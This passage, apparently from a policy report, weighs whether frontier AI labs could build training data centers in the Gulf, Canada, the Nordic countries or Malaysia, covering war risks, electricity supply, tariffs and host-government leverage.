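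Phillips-Robins and colleagues also report that some analysts consider Gulf grids too unreliable for data centers that need constant power. A dedicated gas plant helps, but it has to shut down for maintenance, so the site still needs the grid or a second plant as backup. Heat adds little to the cost. Cooling a 100-megawatt site in a hot climate costs about $60 million more over the site's life than cooling one in Finland.

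Electricity supply wouldn't stop one or two labs from moving to the Gulf, but it would stop the whole industry from doing so. One gigawatt of data centers running at 90 percent of capacity uses 7.9 TWh a year, under 5 percent of the UAE's consumption. AI data centers worldwide will probably need more than 100 GW by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Running 100 GW at 90 percent would take about 790 TWh a year, nearly everything the six Gulf states generated in 2023.

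### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In early March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone struck close to a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

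Cloud companies prepare for accidents by dividing each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. If one zone fails, customers can carry on in another. This backup failed in Bahrain in April, when Amazon lost a second zone to the war and the whole region went offline. In the UAE, the damage affected all three zones to some degree. At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services there as disrupted and had stopped billing customers, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

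On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had avoided the loss. According to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon began advising customers in Bahrain to move after the first damage in March, and most did so before the second zone failed.

A frontier lab could protect its data in the same way, by sending copies of the weights to another country during training. Replacing the computing power would be much harder. A bank that leaves Bahrain needs only a small fraction of the chips in another Amazon region, which Amazon can supply, but a lab that loses a gigawatt of capacity needs another gigawatt, and the labs considered here went abroad because they couldn't get that much at home. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM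 that governments running their own data centers similarly have nowhere to move the work. Emirati officials have explored keeping servers abroad under Emirati law (a "data embassy"), but that would protect a state's records and not a training run.

Iran has also threatened the site that OpenAI may use. In April, its armed forces released a video with a map that they claimed showed Stargate UAE. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain because the center had helped American military intelligence. On November 30, Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) reported a broader threat from Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei said that if Washington resumed the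 war, Iran could target AI data centers linked to American companies to damage the US economy. Because the aim would be economic damage, a lab could not escape that threat by refusing military work.

Saudi Arabia also faces attacks from the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement in Yemen. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport on October 10 killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300, and the country then postponed its main investment conference. In early December, according to Gulf News' *Middle East war*, Saudi air defenses shot down drones heading for Riyadh, and the Saudi-led coalition said it had stopped an attack on a power station on a Red Sea island. An attack on a power station can disable a data center by cutting off its electricity.

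Jasmin said that all of Khazna's existing sites kept running through the conflict and that work on the new campus continued without delay. He credited early purchasing, which had put hundreds of pieces of equipment in storage on the site. Later phases won't have that advantage. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and as of early December traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still well below its prewar level.

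Six people familiar with the UAE's 5 GW project told Reuters in September that the country was revising its plans, and four of them said the capacity would probably be spread across several sites in the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, chambers inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead with modifications. G42 said that work was proceeding as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

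Splitting the campus across more sites makes it less suitable for training. If the UAE builds five 1 GW sites, a lab could still do a large training run at one of them. If it builds twenty 250 MW sites, the same run would need very fast links between sites, and each site would need its own grid connection and backup generators. The safest layout would therefore push the UAE further toward inference.

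### What war does to the finances

Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two war scenarios for their 100-megawatt UAE site. They describe both as highly uncertain because good data on the war's effects are scarce.

| Scenario | Added delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of upfront cost | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
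| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

A prolonged war lowers the value of the UAE site by about 11 percentage points. A one-year delay accounts for roughly half of that, and insurance and higher construction costs account for the rest.

In the table, the American site faces no extra delay. Energy favoritism would delay it, which could reverse the ranking. With a one-year delay, the UAE would be ahead of the United States by almost 4 points in the short war and behind by about 2 in the prolonged one. With a delay of more than roughly 16 months, the UAE would be ahead in both.

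The assumed insurance costs look too low for the UAE, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage. If that is a yearly price, the rate is 5 percent, five times the one in their worse scenario, and covering a $4 billion site would cost $200 million a year. Paying 5 percent instead of 1 percent for twelve years would remove a further 13 percent or so of the site's value, leaving it worth about a fifth less than the American one. A lab would accept such a loss only if the wait at home were around four years.

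Insurance prices at the start of a war rarely last twelve years, and some measures of financial risk in the Gulf had steadied by the spring. But insurers also reduced the amount they would cover, so a lab might be unable to insure a multibillion-dollar site fully at any price. A host government that badly wanted the tenant could promise to cover the uninsured portion.

Protecting a data center from intruders costs much less than defending it against missiles. Consultants' estimates in EnterpriseAM put fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million, and advanced security at up to 5 percent of construction costs. The state would presumably pay for the interceptors and radar needed to stop missiles.

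For a lab with no power at home, even these risks may be acceptable. A 5 percent chance of losing the site each year compounds to 46 percent over twelve years, still below the 71 percent at which building abroad stops making sense. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects construction to continue and points to Ukraine, which has kept building computing infrastructure under Russian attack. The comparison is weaker for a lab than for a country, because a lab can consider other places, such as Canada or Norway, while Ukraine has to build within its own borders.

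### The host's leverage once the money is spent

Before a company builds, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so the host government offers good terms. Afterward the company can't move the building, and the government can ask for more. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain, usually citing oil fields and mines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the same shift in data centers. A government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its territory, and it can require local partners, impose taxes or press the company to share knowledge.

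Most of a data center's value is in chips that the company replaces every few years, whereas an oil field can produce for decades. The company can refuse to invest in new chips, so a government that seized a site or doubled the rent would gain a few years of use from aging chips and probably lose the next generation.

In the Gulf, the host has also put up much of the money. If G42 or DataVolt owns the building and a state utility has built a power plant for it, the owner and the utility bear most of the loss when the hall sits empty. Humain wants to sign customers before it builds, then use their contracts to attract outside finance. A frontier lab has considerable bargaining power while Humain is looking for its first large tenants.

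The lab's bargaining power depends on having other options, and energy favoritism at home would take away the best one. A lab that can return to Texas will leave if the host raises the rent too far, but one whose home government has put it at the back of the queue for power may have to pay, because moving to a third country would take two or three years. The host would know this, since the home government's policy would be public. Before shipping its chips, a lab in that position should sign a contract that covers the rent, the power supply and its right to remove the chips. It should also avoid putting all its training in one country.

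Gulf governments also have influence as shareholders. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Qatar's sovereign fund is also an investor. Neither holds the 5 percent stake that Anthropic would have to disclose in its prospectus. Lee reports that funds in the region have discussed joining an OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The same government could become a lab's landlord, power supplier, customer and investor. Owning shares gives the government a reason to want the lab to succeed, which makes seizure less likely, but it also gives the lab another reason to agree to the government's requests.

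China is the other concern. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and G42 has sold its interests in Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment and AI chips. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said in May. But the promise doesn't cover every Emirati institution. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that the Abu Dhabi funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China. Park also said that Huawei has run a cloud region in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Such investments give a host government a relationship to protect with China, the country that would most like to have an American lab's secrets, though they aren't evidence that the government would pass those secrets on.

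### How far dependence on America restrains the host

Gulf governments have strong reasons to treat American labs well. Nvidia supplies nearly all of the UAE's approved AI chips, and the main alternatives, AMD and Qualcomm, need the same US approvals. G42 can buy advanced chips without individual licenses only until April 2027. Much of the software also comes from American companies, and a model that stops receiving updates soon falls behind. The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on the United States for defense, and American forces protect the oil tankers that still pass through Hormuz. Soliman sees a "genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies.

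This makes an outright seizure unlikely, because a government that took an American data center could lose its chip supply and put its defense ties at risk. It offers less protection against smaller demands, such as higher fees or a share of the computing for local use, because Washington might not think them worth a dispute. The Gulf's dependence on the United States may also decline. Soliman says the Gulf is seeking a degree of autonomy that "no single external power can fully gatekeep", through open-source models, cheap energy and its own capital. Chips already in the country would keep working for years after a cutoff.

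American forces help protect the Gulf states, but their presence is also why Iran attacked those states.

The restraint is also weaker when favoritism drives a lab abroad. Gulf governments depend mainly on the US government, which controls the chip approvals and the troops, so a lab in Abu Dhabi is safe from its host to the extent that Washington would defend it. But in this case Washington would already have put a public project ahead of the lab, so it might not object if Abu Dhabi raised the rent. It could even ask the UAE to reserve the campus for the public project, and the UAE would have the same reasons to agree that it now has for treating American companies well.

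## Canada and the Nordic countries: hydropower, grid limits and public consent

A lab could avoid most of the Gulf's dangers by building in Canada or the Nordic countries. They are stable democracies with independent courts, cool climates and plenty of low-carbon electricity. In the Carnegie model, Finland and Canada both overtake the United States if American projects are delayed by a year.

Getting a gigawatt in Canada or the Nordic countries is much harder than the ranking suggests. Canada's hydropower provinces used to have spare electricity but now ration it, and several Nordic governments have become less generous to data centers. A foreign lab has a weak case for rationed power because its training run creates few local jobs and serves no local customers.

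### Québec's minister decides who connects

Québec began trying to attract data centers in 2016. It offered cheap hydropower, cold weather and a single public utility, Hydro-Québec, that generates, transmits and distributes the electricity. The province began restricting data centers after its electricity surplus shrank. According to Mondaq's *Data centre regulation in Québec*, any project of 5 megawatts or more has needed a minister's authorization since 2023, and a law passed in June 2025 tightened the criteria by requiring applicants to show how a project fits the province's economic, social and environmental priorities. A gigawatt training site, at 200 times the threshold, would need this authorization.

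Québec's data centers are still small. Hydro-Québec's *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026), a filing with the provincial energy regulator, lists 20 accounts above the threshold, with a combined peak of 187 megawatts in 2025. Niquet (2026), in *Les centres de données veulent l'équivalent en électricité de 2 millions*, cites a Radio-Canada report that the government is considering data center requests for another 2,500 megawatts, about half of all the power requested by large customers. Yet Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) forecasts only about 1,000 megawatts for the whole sector by 2035. If that is right, most of the requests will fail or be delayed, and all of Québec's data centers together will use about as much power as one frontier training site.

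Data centers that do connect will probably pay more. In February 2026, Hydro-Québec asked the regulator to approve an average rate of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for data centers, roughly double what large industrial customers pay. Its old dams produce power for far less, but the utility wants data centers to pay the cost of new supply. It would also hold each data center to a ten-year schedule for increasing its demand. A data center that fell far behind schedule would pay a penalty, and one that exceeded it by more than 10 percent would pay double the normal energy charge on the excess.

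Thirteen Canadian cents is a little over 9 US cents, about a quarter more than the 7.5 cents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for the United States. In their model, a price rise of that size costs a 100-megawatt site $110 million, less than a three-month delay would cost, so a lab in a hurry would accept it. But they also list cheap power among Canada's advantages, and the new rate would remove that advantage in the province best known for hydropower.

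The rate isn't final. In January, the provincial cabinet issued two decrees supporting higher prices for data centers and cryptocurrency miners, and several companies sued. The government argued that the decrees were only suggestions, but Justice Élif Oral disagreed because the law obliges the regulator to take such statements into account, according to Droit-inc's *Jusqu’où Québec peut-il guider la Régie de l’énergie?* (2026). Oral struck down both decrees on October 26. BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026) reports that the utility is still pursuing its request.

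Hearings were to continue in December, according to Narcity's *Google and environmental group to question Hydro-Québec consultants on data centres* (2026). Google wants the regulator to reject the rate and argues in its evidence (Google, 2026) that data centers shouldn't have to pay the full cost of new generation.

The judgment may somewhat reassure a foreign lab, because private companies challenged the provincial government's energy policy in court and won within a year. But the case was only about prices, and the minister can still refuse a connection.

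### British Columbia, Alberta and the federal government

Under British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*, AI and data center projects of 10 megawatts or more must compete for power, as must plants that make hydrogen for export. Bidders compete on price and on their economic, community, environmental and "data sovereignty" benefits (data sovereignty usually means keeping a country's data under its own control). The Government of British Columbia (2026) set a target of up to 400 megawatts for the first two years. Of that, 300 megawatts are for AI, less than a third of what a one-gigawatt site needs. Traditional industries, including liquefied natural gas, don't have to compete (CFJC Today, *B.C. says AI and data centre projects must compete for power*, 2026).

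Timing is as much an obstacle as size. The first contest opened on February 1, 2026, and closed to new applicants five weeks later. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, expects to hold the next one in early 2028, so a lab that decided today to leave the United States would have to wait more than a year to apply.

Alberta is the most welcoming province for developers who bring their own power. In 2025, its grid operator received requests for more than 16 gigawatts from large users, mostly data centers, and capped new connections at 1,200 megawatts through 2028. The province encourages the remaining developers to generate power on site from its abundant natural gas. The largest proposal, Wonder Valley, would eventually reach 7.5 gigawatts near Grande Prairie. Such a campus would not be clean, and it would be slow to build because it would need the same scarce turbines that American developers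 are waiting for.

Alberta also planned a 2 percent charge on investment in data centers of 75 megawatts or more. The charge on a $4 billion, 100-megawatt site would be about $80 million, less than the cost of two months' delay. According to Hydro-Québec's February filing, Ontario and Manitoba had paused data center connections while they decided on a policy.

Canada's federal government is more enthusiastic about data centers than most of the provinces are. Le Journal de Joliette's *Le nombre de centres de données pourrait exploser au pays* (2026) describes a briefing for the federal AI minister, written for pitches to international investors, that anticipates a massive increase in Canadian data center capacity. But the provinces control most of the electricity, so a federal minister who invites a lab to Canada may have no power to offer it.

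Ottawa's own money goes mainly to "sovereign compute", meaning computing power for Canadian researchers and companies. The government committed C$2 billion to this in 2024. That would buy less than half of a 100-megawatt site at Carnegie's prices, so the program doesn't yet compete with frontier labs for much power.

### The Nordic countries

The best-known Nordic AI site is Stargate Norway, near Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle. OpenAI announced it in July 2025 with Nscale, its partner in the British project, and the Norwegian industrial group Aker. They planned 230 megawatts at first and another 290 later, so the finished site would be about half the size of a gigawatt training cluster. Two months after the announcement, Microsoft signed a five-year, $6.2 billion contract for computing there, which made Microsoft the site's largest customer on record, ahead of OpenAI.

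Narvik is a sensible choice because northern Norway has more hydropower than its transmission lines can carry south. Power there is usually much cheaper than in Oslo. Each new large customer would reduce the surplus, and elsewhere in Norway the grid already has little spare capacity. In 2023, the ammunition maker Nammo wanted to expand its plant at Raufoss to supply Ukraine, but found that a data center for the video app TikTok had taken the area's spare capacity. Norway's grid companies had been allocating capacity roughly in the order customers applied, and many Norwegians thought that an ammunition factory should have come first.

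Norway's government has since begun to judge data centers by their usefulness. In 2025, it proposed a temporary ban on new data centers for the most power-intensive cryptocurrency mining, saying they brought little to local communities. By that standard, an AI lab would probably get priority over a cryptocurrency miner but not over the ammunition maker Nammo.

Sweden and Finland have turned to higher electricity taxes. Sweden ended its tax break for data centers in July 2023, and they now pay the full rate of around 0.4 kronor (about 4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. In the Carnegie model, an extra charge of that size would cost a 100-megawatt site roughly $235 million. Finland's government announced in 2025 that it would move data centers to the full rate in July 2026, adding a little over 2 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. That would lower the value of a Finnish site by about 1.5 percent, enough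 to move Finland down a place or two in the Carnegie ranking if the ranking doesn't already include the increase.

Neither tax has driven developers away. The Canadian investor Brookfield plans up to 750 megawatts of data center capacity at Strängnäs, west of Stockholm. In Finland, Google runs a large data center in a former paper mill at Hamina, and Nebius has one at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki.

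Denmark and Iceland have less to offer a frontier lab. Denmark hosts data centers for Apple, Google and Meta, but its power comes largely from wind. On calm days it imports hydropower from Norway and Sweden, so a training site there would draw on the same reservoirs as a site in Norway. Iceland's geothermal and hydroelectric plants generate only about 20 TWh a year. A one-gigawatt site would take 40 percent of that, and in recent dry winters the state power company has had to cut deliveries to aluminum smelters and data centers.

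### What a 5-gigawatt campus would do

The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would use about 39 TWh a year. The table compares that with Québec and Norway, two of the largest hydropower systems in Canada and the Nordic countries. The Québec figures come from Hydro-Québec's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and count all the energy the utility delivered inside and outside the province. The Norwegian figures count electricity generated in the country.

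| | Québec, 2025 | Norway, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual supply | 212 TWh | about 157 TWh |
| Share a 5 GW campus would use | 19% | 25% |
| Share a 1 GW site would use | 4% | 5% |
| Sales to outside markets minus purchases | −3 TWh | about +18 TWh |
| The same, with the campus and no new supply | −43 TWh | about −21 TWh |

Norway could supply a gigawatt site and still export power. The full campus would make it a large importer, and Denmark, Germany and Britain would lose a supplier.

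Québec is already short of hydropower. Low rain and snowfall since 2023 have left its reservoirs at historic lows, and in 2025 Hydro-Québec bought 15.2 TWh from its neighbors and sold them 11.8 TWh. In the first quarter of 2026, it again cut short-term exports and bought more power, even at high prices, to protect the province's own supply (Hydro-Québec, 2026). Two new transmission lines also connect Québec to New York City and New England, so an American lab in Québec could compete with American households for the same hydropower.

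HeadTopics' *Hydro-Quebec plans 24,000 MW of new capacity by 2041 as demand grows* (2026) summarizes a supply plan that forecasts possible energy deficits from 2029 even under normal conditions, so the province can't count on better weather to fix the problem. A lab that started building in 2027 would connect at about the time those deficits could begin. The plan projects that demand will grow by 60 TWh by 2041 as people buy electric cars, convert buildings from fossil fuels and build data centers. The campus alone would use two-thirds as much electricity as all that growth.

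Québec would have to build the extra supply, most likely from wind. In April 2026, Hydro-Québec (2026) invited bids for 1,500 to 3,000 megawatts of wind power, enough to generate 5 to 10 TWh a year. The campus would need nearly 12,000 megawatts of turbines, equal to four to eight such tenders, plus some way to keep running on calm days.

Demand in Québec peaks on winter mornings, when its many electrically heated homes draw power at once. The 2025–26 peak was 41.5 gigawatts, at 8 a.m. on January 24, and the campus would have added up to 12 percent to that. A lab could reduce the strain by agreeing to pause training during cold snaps, as it could on August afternoons in the Gulf. Hydro-Québec's existing customers have already offered to cut their use by 2.7 gigawatts at such times.

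In principle, the 13-cent rate protects everyone else from these costs. The campus would pay about C$5 billion a year, far more than the C$2.9 billion that all of Québec's large industrial customers paid in 2025 for 54 TWh. But because the rate roughly equals the cost of new supply, Hydro-Québec would make little profit while taking a long-term risk. Wind farms last 25 years or more, while a lab replaces its chips every four or so, and a lab that had left the United States because of energy favoritism might return when the policy changed. Québec would then have to find another buyer for the power or raise other customers' bills. A ten-year schedule with penalties is a sensible precaution, although it covers less than half of a wind farm's life.

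The effect on prices would be more direct in Norway, where power trades on a market and a new gigawatt of demand raises the price for every buyer in the same area. Since October 2025, Norwegian households have been able to choose a fixed price, with the state paying the difference when the market price is higher. That protects those households from a data center's effect on prices but moves the cost to the national budget. Smelters and other factories without long-term contracts would pay the higher price.

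### How a host says no

A government short of electricity has to decide which customers get it first, and the usual criteria, such as permanent jobs, put a foreign lab at a disadvantage. An aluminum smelter employs hundreds of people for decades and often supports a whole town, while a data center needs many builders but few permanent staff. In Québec, Le Journal de Joliette's *L'ouverture aux centres de données d'Hydro-Québec inquiète les industriels* quotes Norma Kozhaya, chief economist of the province's main employers' council, as saying that some members might delay expansions because they weren't sure of getting power. She accepts that Québec needs some data centers but says they shouldn't get power ahead of other industries, even if they pay more.

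Sovereignty is another common test. Québec's government has said it wants data centers partly to keep its citizens' data out of reach of large American technology companies, and British Columbia awards credit for the same kind of benefit. An OpenAI or Anthropic training run does nothing for that goal, and building a data center locally doesn't guarantee it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value. The data end in 2024 and leave many operators unidentified, so the true share could be higher.

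Voters may also resent supplying electricity to American companies. On November 5, the environmental group Équiterre called for a moratorium on data centers in Québec. CTV News' *Data centres* (2026) summarized its demand as a proper analysis before the province offers its electricity to "American billionaires". According to an inventory discussed in 98.5 FM's *Géographie des centres de données*, American companies were behind every newly announced project in the province, and 72 large data centers used 3 percent of Québec's electricity. That percentage looks too high, though it may still influence the public debate. Hydro-Québec's figures imply less than 1 percent, and 3 percent is about what the data centers would use if they drew all the power they're authorized to take.

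Trade disputes with Washington make this resentment worse. In March 2025, Ontario responded to American tariffs by adding a 25 percent surcharge to electricity sold to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. It suspended the surcharge a day later, after President Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminum. A province willing to use exported electricity as leverage could also use the supply to an American data center, particularly if the contract came up for renewal during a dispute. American labs would be an awkward target, though, if their own government had pushed them out.

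New power plants and lines also need land, and Indigenous peoples have legal claims to much of it. Canadian governments must consult them before approving projects that could affect their rights. Two Innu communities are suing Hydro-Québec for C$2.2 billion, plus a share of its profits, over the Churchill Falls dam in Labrador. In October 2025, the Kitigan Zibi Anishinabeg sued Hydro-Québec and three public bodies for C$5 billion, partly over another dam. Hydro-Québec is contesting both claims. Both involve dams built decades ago, so the utility has a strong reason to get consent before it builds anything else.

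Developers can gain consent by offering local communities a share of the project. Hydro-Québec has agreed to develop up to 6,000 megawatts of wind power in eastern Québec with a Mi'gmaq company and an alliance made up of municipalities and a Wolastoqiyik community. BLG (2026), a Canadian law firm, advises energy developers to arrange such partnerships early and warns that dams and transmission lines have long lead times. Without consent, a project can face legal trouble even after it is built. In 2021, Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licenses for two wind farms already running at Fosen violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders. The settlements took more than two more years.

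A lab can also earn some local goodwill by heating homes with waste heat from its data centers. Microsoft plans to do this near Helsinki, where the Finnish energy company Fortum will pipe the heat through the district heating network. This works well in a cold country and gives residents something in return for the electricity the data centers use. It would probably do more for a lab's local reputation than a few dozen permanent jobs.

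A government that already ranks industrial users by national benefit could easily put a public AI project first. Québec's minister already approves every large connection, and British Columbia could reserve part of its next 400 megawatts for a Canadian project under its existing procedure. If energy favoritism in the United States prompted Canada or Norway to start a public AI project, American labs could be ranked below it too.

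### What legal stability is worth

The chance that Canada or Finland would seize a data center, or that someone would bomb one there, is close to zero. If moving there saved a lab a year, worth $543 million, the lab could therefore spend nearly that much on higher costs and still come out ahead. Québec's proposed rate would take about a fifth of that amount, and Sweden's electricity tax would take less than half. The savings on cooling are small by comparison, so the climate is a much weaker reason to build there than the courts' protection against seizure.

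The lab still needs to save a year by building abroad, and the Carnegie timelines leave out the stage at which Québec and British Columbia ration power. Waiting for British Columbia's 2028 competition for power would use up that year before construction began. A lab with no power at home might still wait, but it would need to win the competition and then find most of its gigawatt elsewhere.

A lab could get power sooner by renting from a company that already has an allocation. Data centers in Québec may draw about 660 megawatts under their existing authorizations and so far use fewer than 190 at their peak. The unused power, around 470 megawatts, is the largest block in the province that wouldn't need a new decision from the minister. But it is divided among 20 accounts, whose owners presumably plan to use it. A lab could run experiments or serve customers there, but it would have trouble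 finding enough capacity for a frontier training run.

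## Southeast Asia: data centers in Malaysia and its neighbors

Singapore is the best available test of whether the data center industry moves abroad when a government denies it sites at home. Its restrictions are older than Québec's, which are too recent to show where rejected data centers will go. Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and developers began building across the border in Malaysia.

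### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore has little land and imports nearly all of its fuel. *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2021) reports that the government had approved 768 megawatts of data centers on state industrial land in five years, up from 307 megawatts in the previous five. The government therefore paused both the release of state land for data centers and new construction on state land already in use. By 2021, Singapore had about 1,000 megawatts of data centers, which used 7 percent of its electricity. The pause ended in 2022, but in the next application round the government provisionally awarded only 80 megawatts, to four companies.

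Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore, had a single 10-megawatt data center in 2021. It was built by Keppel, a company linked to the Singapore government, and other operators quickly copied it, according to Lim in *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. In *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone*, published in January 2025, the research firm DC Byte counted 397 megawatts in operation, and by the end of that year it counted more than 900. The figure of 1,500 megawatts by 2024 that appears in some accounts includes sites that were still under construction or only planned, according to w.media's *Johor*.

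The move started slowly. Johor got its first large modern data center about two years after the pause, and it took more than five years after the pause for the state to reach 400 megawatts. Building is much faster now. Lim reports that Chinese operators, the fastest in the industry, finish projects in nine to 12 months.

### How much of the growth the pause caused

Singapore approved about 154 megawatts a year before the pause. At that rate, a three-year pause denied developers about 460 megawatts, half of what Johor had in operation at the end of 2025. Including the capacity denied by the tight limits that followed brings the total to about 1,000 megawatts by the end of 2025, enough to account for all of Johor's operating capacity.

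These estimates assume that every rejected project went to Johor, which surely overstates the effect of Singapore's three-year pause, and that demand in Singapore would have stayed flat, which understates it. But the pause can't account for Johor's plans under any reasonable assumptions. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia’s resource anxiety tests Asia’s fastest data centre build-out*, the property firm JLL expects the state's capacity to grow eightfold to 7,000 megawatts, about 15 times the capacity denied during the pause.

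The timing also points to other causes. Johor's capacity more than doubled in 2025, three years after the pause formally ended. Nikkei's *Malaysia's data center boom* credits the surge in demand for generative AI since late 2022 and the efforts of technology manufacturers to diversify away from China. Malaysia also offered tax exemptions and electricity at roughly half Singapore's price. Its Green Lane program, introduced in 2023, cut the wait for a grid connection from between 36 and 48 months to 12, according to White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia’s data centre boom?*

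Like Johor, the Indonesian island of Batam is close to Singapore, has its own special economic zone, and stood to gain from Singapore's pause. Yet DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) found only 8 megawatts operating there in mid-2025, compared with 487 in Johor. One operator that had bought land in both places told Lim that it built in Johor first because approvals were quicker. The pause gave developers a reason to leave Singapore, but where they went depended heavily on how fast the host could approve and connect them.

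Moving data centers from Singapore to Johor was unusually easy. Many of them serve users in Singapore, who are close enough to hardly notice the difference. Singapore's government also encouraged the move by signing economic partnerships and directing companies to special zones in Johor and Batam. A lab leaving the United States would have to go much further, probably without its government's help, and would need a far larger site than Keppel's 10-megawatt one.

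### How much power Malaysia can spare

Malaysia has approved 117 data centers, 55 of which were operating by November 12, according to The Business Times' *因美国将部分公司列入黑名单，马来西亚将向数据中心发出警示*. Another 24 applications are under review. Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟定数据中心自行供应水电条例* reports that data centers were using 1,374 megawatts in August 2026.

Forecasts of their future demand differ widely. The table lists three from Malaysia's energy ministry and one from AMRO (2026), an economic research organization serving Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. The ministry's forecasts appear in Malay Mail's *Putrajaya* (2025), *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%* and The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*.

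| Forecast | Year it covers | Data center power |
|---|---|---|
| AMRO, July 2026 | 2029 | 3 to 4 GW of capacity |
| Energy ministry, February 2025 | 2030 | 12.9 GW |
| Energy ministry, July 2026 | 2035 | 8.4 GW on average (73 TWh a year) |
| Energy ministry, February 2025 | 2040 | 20.9 GW |
| Energy ministry, November 2026 | 2050 | about 10.5 GW (21% of demand) |

The ministry's latest forecast for 2050 is half its earlier forecast for 2040. The highest figures probably rely on developers' requests, which have been a poor guide to actual use. In mid-2025, developers had requested more than 1.2 gigawatts for data centers in Johor, which were using about half of that.

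CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* puts electricity consumption on the peninsula, where nearly all of Malaysia's data centers are, at about 142 TWh in 2026. A 5 GW campus would need 39 TWh a year, or 28 percent of that, a larger share than in the UAE or Norway. Malaysia as a whole, including its states on Borneo, generates more, probably around 200 TWh, which would lower the campus's share to about a fifth, but no cable yet carries power from Borneo's dams to the peninsula.

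The campus would also add 23 percent to the peninsula's peak demand of 21.3 gigawatts. Malaysia's own natural gas has helped it cope while the Iran war disrupts shipments of liquefied gas, but the country doesn't have enough power plants to burn it. The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* reports that Malaysia must add 9 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity by 2032 and that none will be added in 2026 or 2027. A lab that wanted a gigawatt before 2028 would therefore have to get it from existing plants, which already face rising demand from other customers.

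In August, existing data centers had contracts for 2,346 megawatts, about 970 more than they used. The unused power is nearly enough for a frontier training site but, as in Québec, it is divided among many data centers. Malaysia now expects operators to use at least 85 percent of the power they declare in their first four years. Lim puts the penalty at 2.74 Singapore dollars (about $2.10) per kilowatt of shortfall. A gigawatt site using half its allocation would owe about $750,000 each time the charge applied, too little to make a lab give up power it might need later.

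### What Malaysia charges and whom it approves

Malaysia has tried to protect households from the costs of data centers. Free Malaysia Today's *Tarif air tak akan naik semata-mata untuk tampung pusat data* (2025) describes a "user pays" rule that makes data centers cover the extra cost of strengthening the grid for them. Data centers connected at very high voltage also have their own tariff category. In November 2026, the government announced a separate wholesale market for large electricity users to safeguard supply for households and factories.

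Power in Malaysia is cheaper than in Singapore but more expensive than in the United States. Lim's figures for Johor imply a price of 10 to 13.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a third to four-fifths more than the American price in the Carnegie model. On a 100-megawatt site, the higher price would add about $150 million to $350 million in costs. A lab that saved a year by moving would still gain $190 million to $400 million overall. But if a disaster would cost the lab $14 billion, a 1.4 to 2.8 percent chance of one would cancel that gain.

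Malaysia's approval policy favors AI companies. Free Malaysia Today's *National grids can still supply enough power for data centres, says PM* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament in February 2026 that the government had limited new data centers unrelated to AI for the past couple of years. CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* notes that Anwar didn't define an AI data center, so other companies may relabel their projects to qualify. A frontier lab wouldn't need to relabel its projects because they are already for AI.

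Malaysiakini's *Govt mulls requiring data centres to manage own water supply* reports that Malaysia's federal task force approves data centers only where there is surplus power and water, and that the government may require them to supply their own. A lab that had to build its own gas plant would have to wait for turbines.

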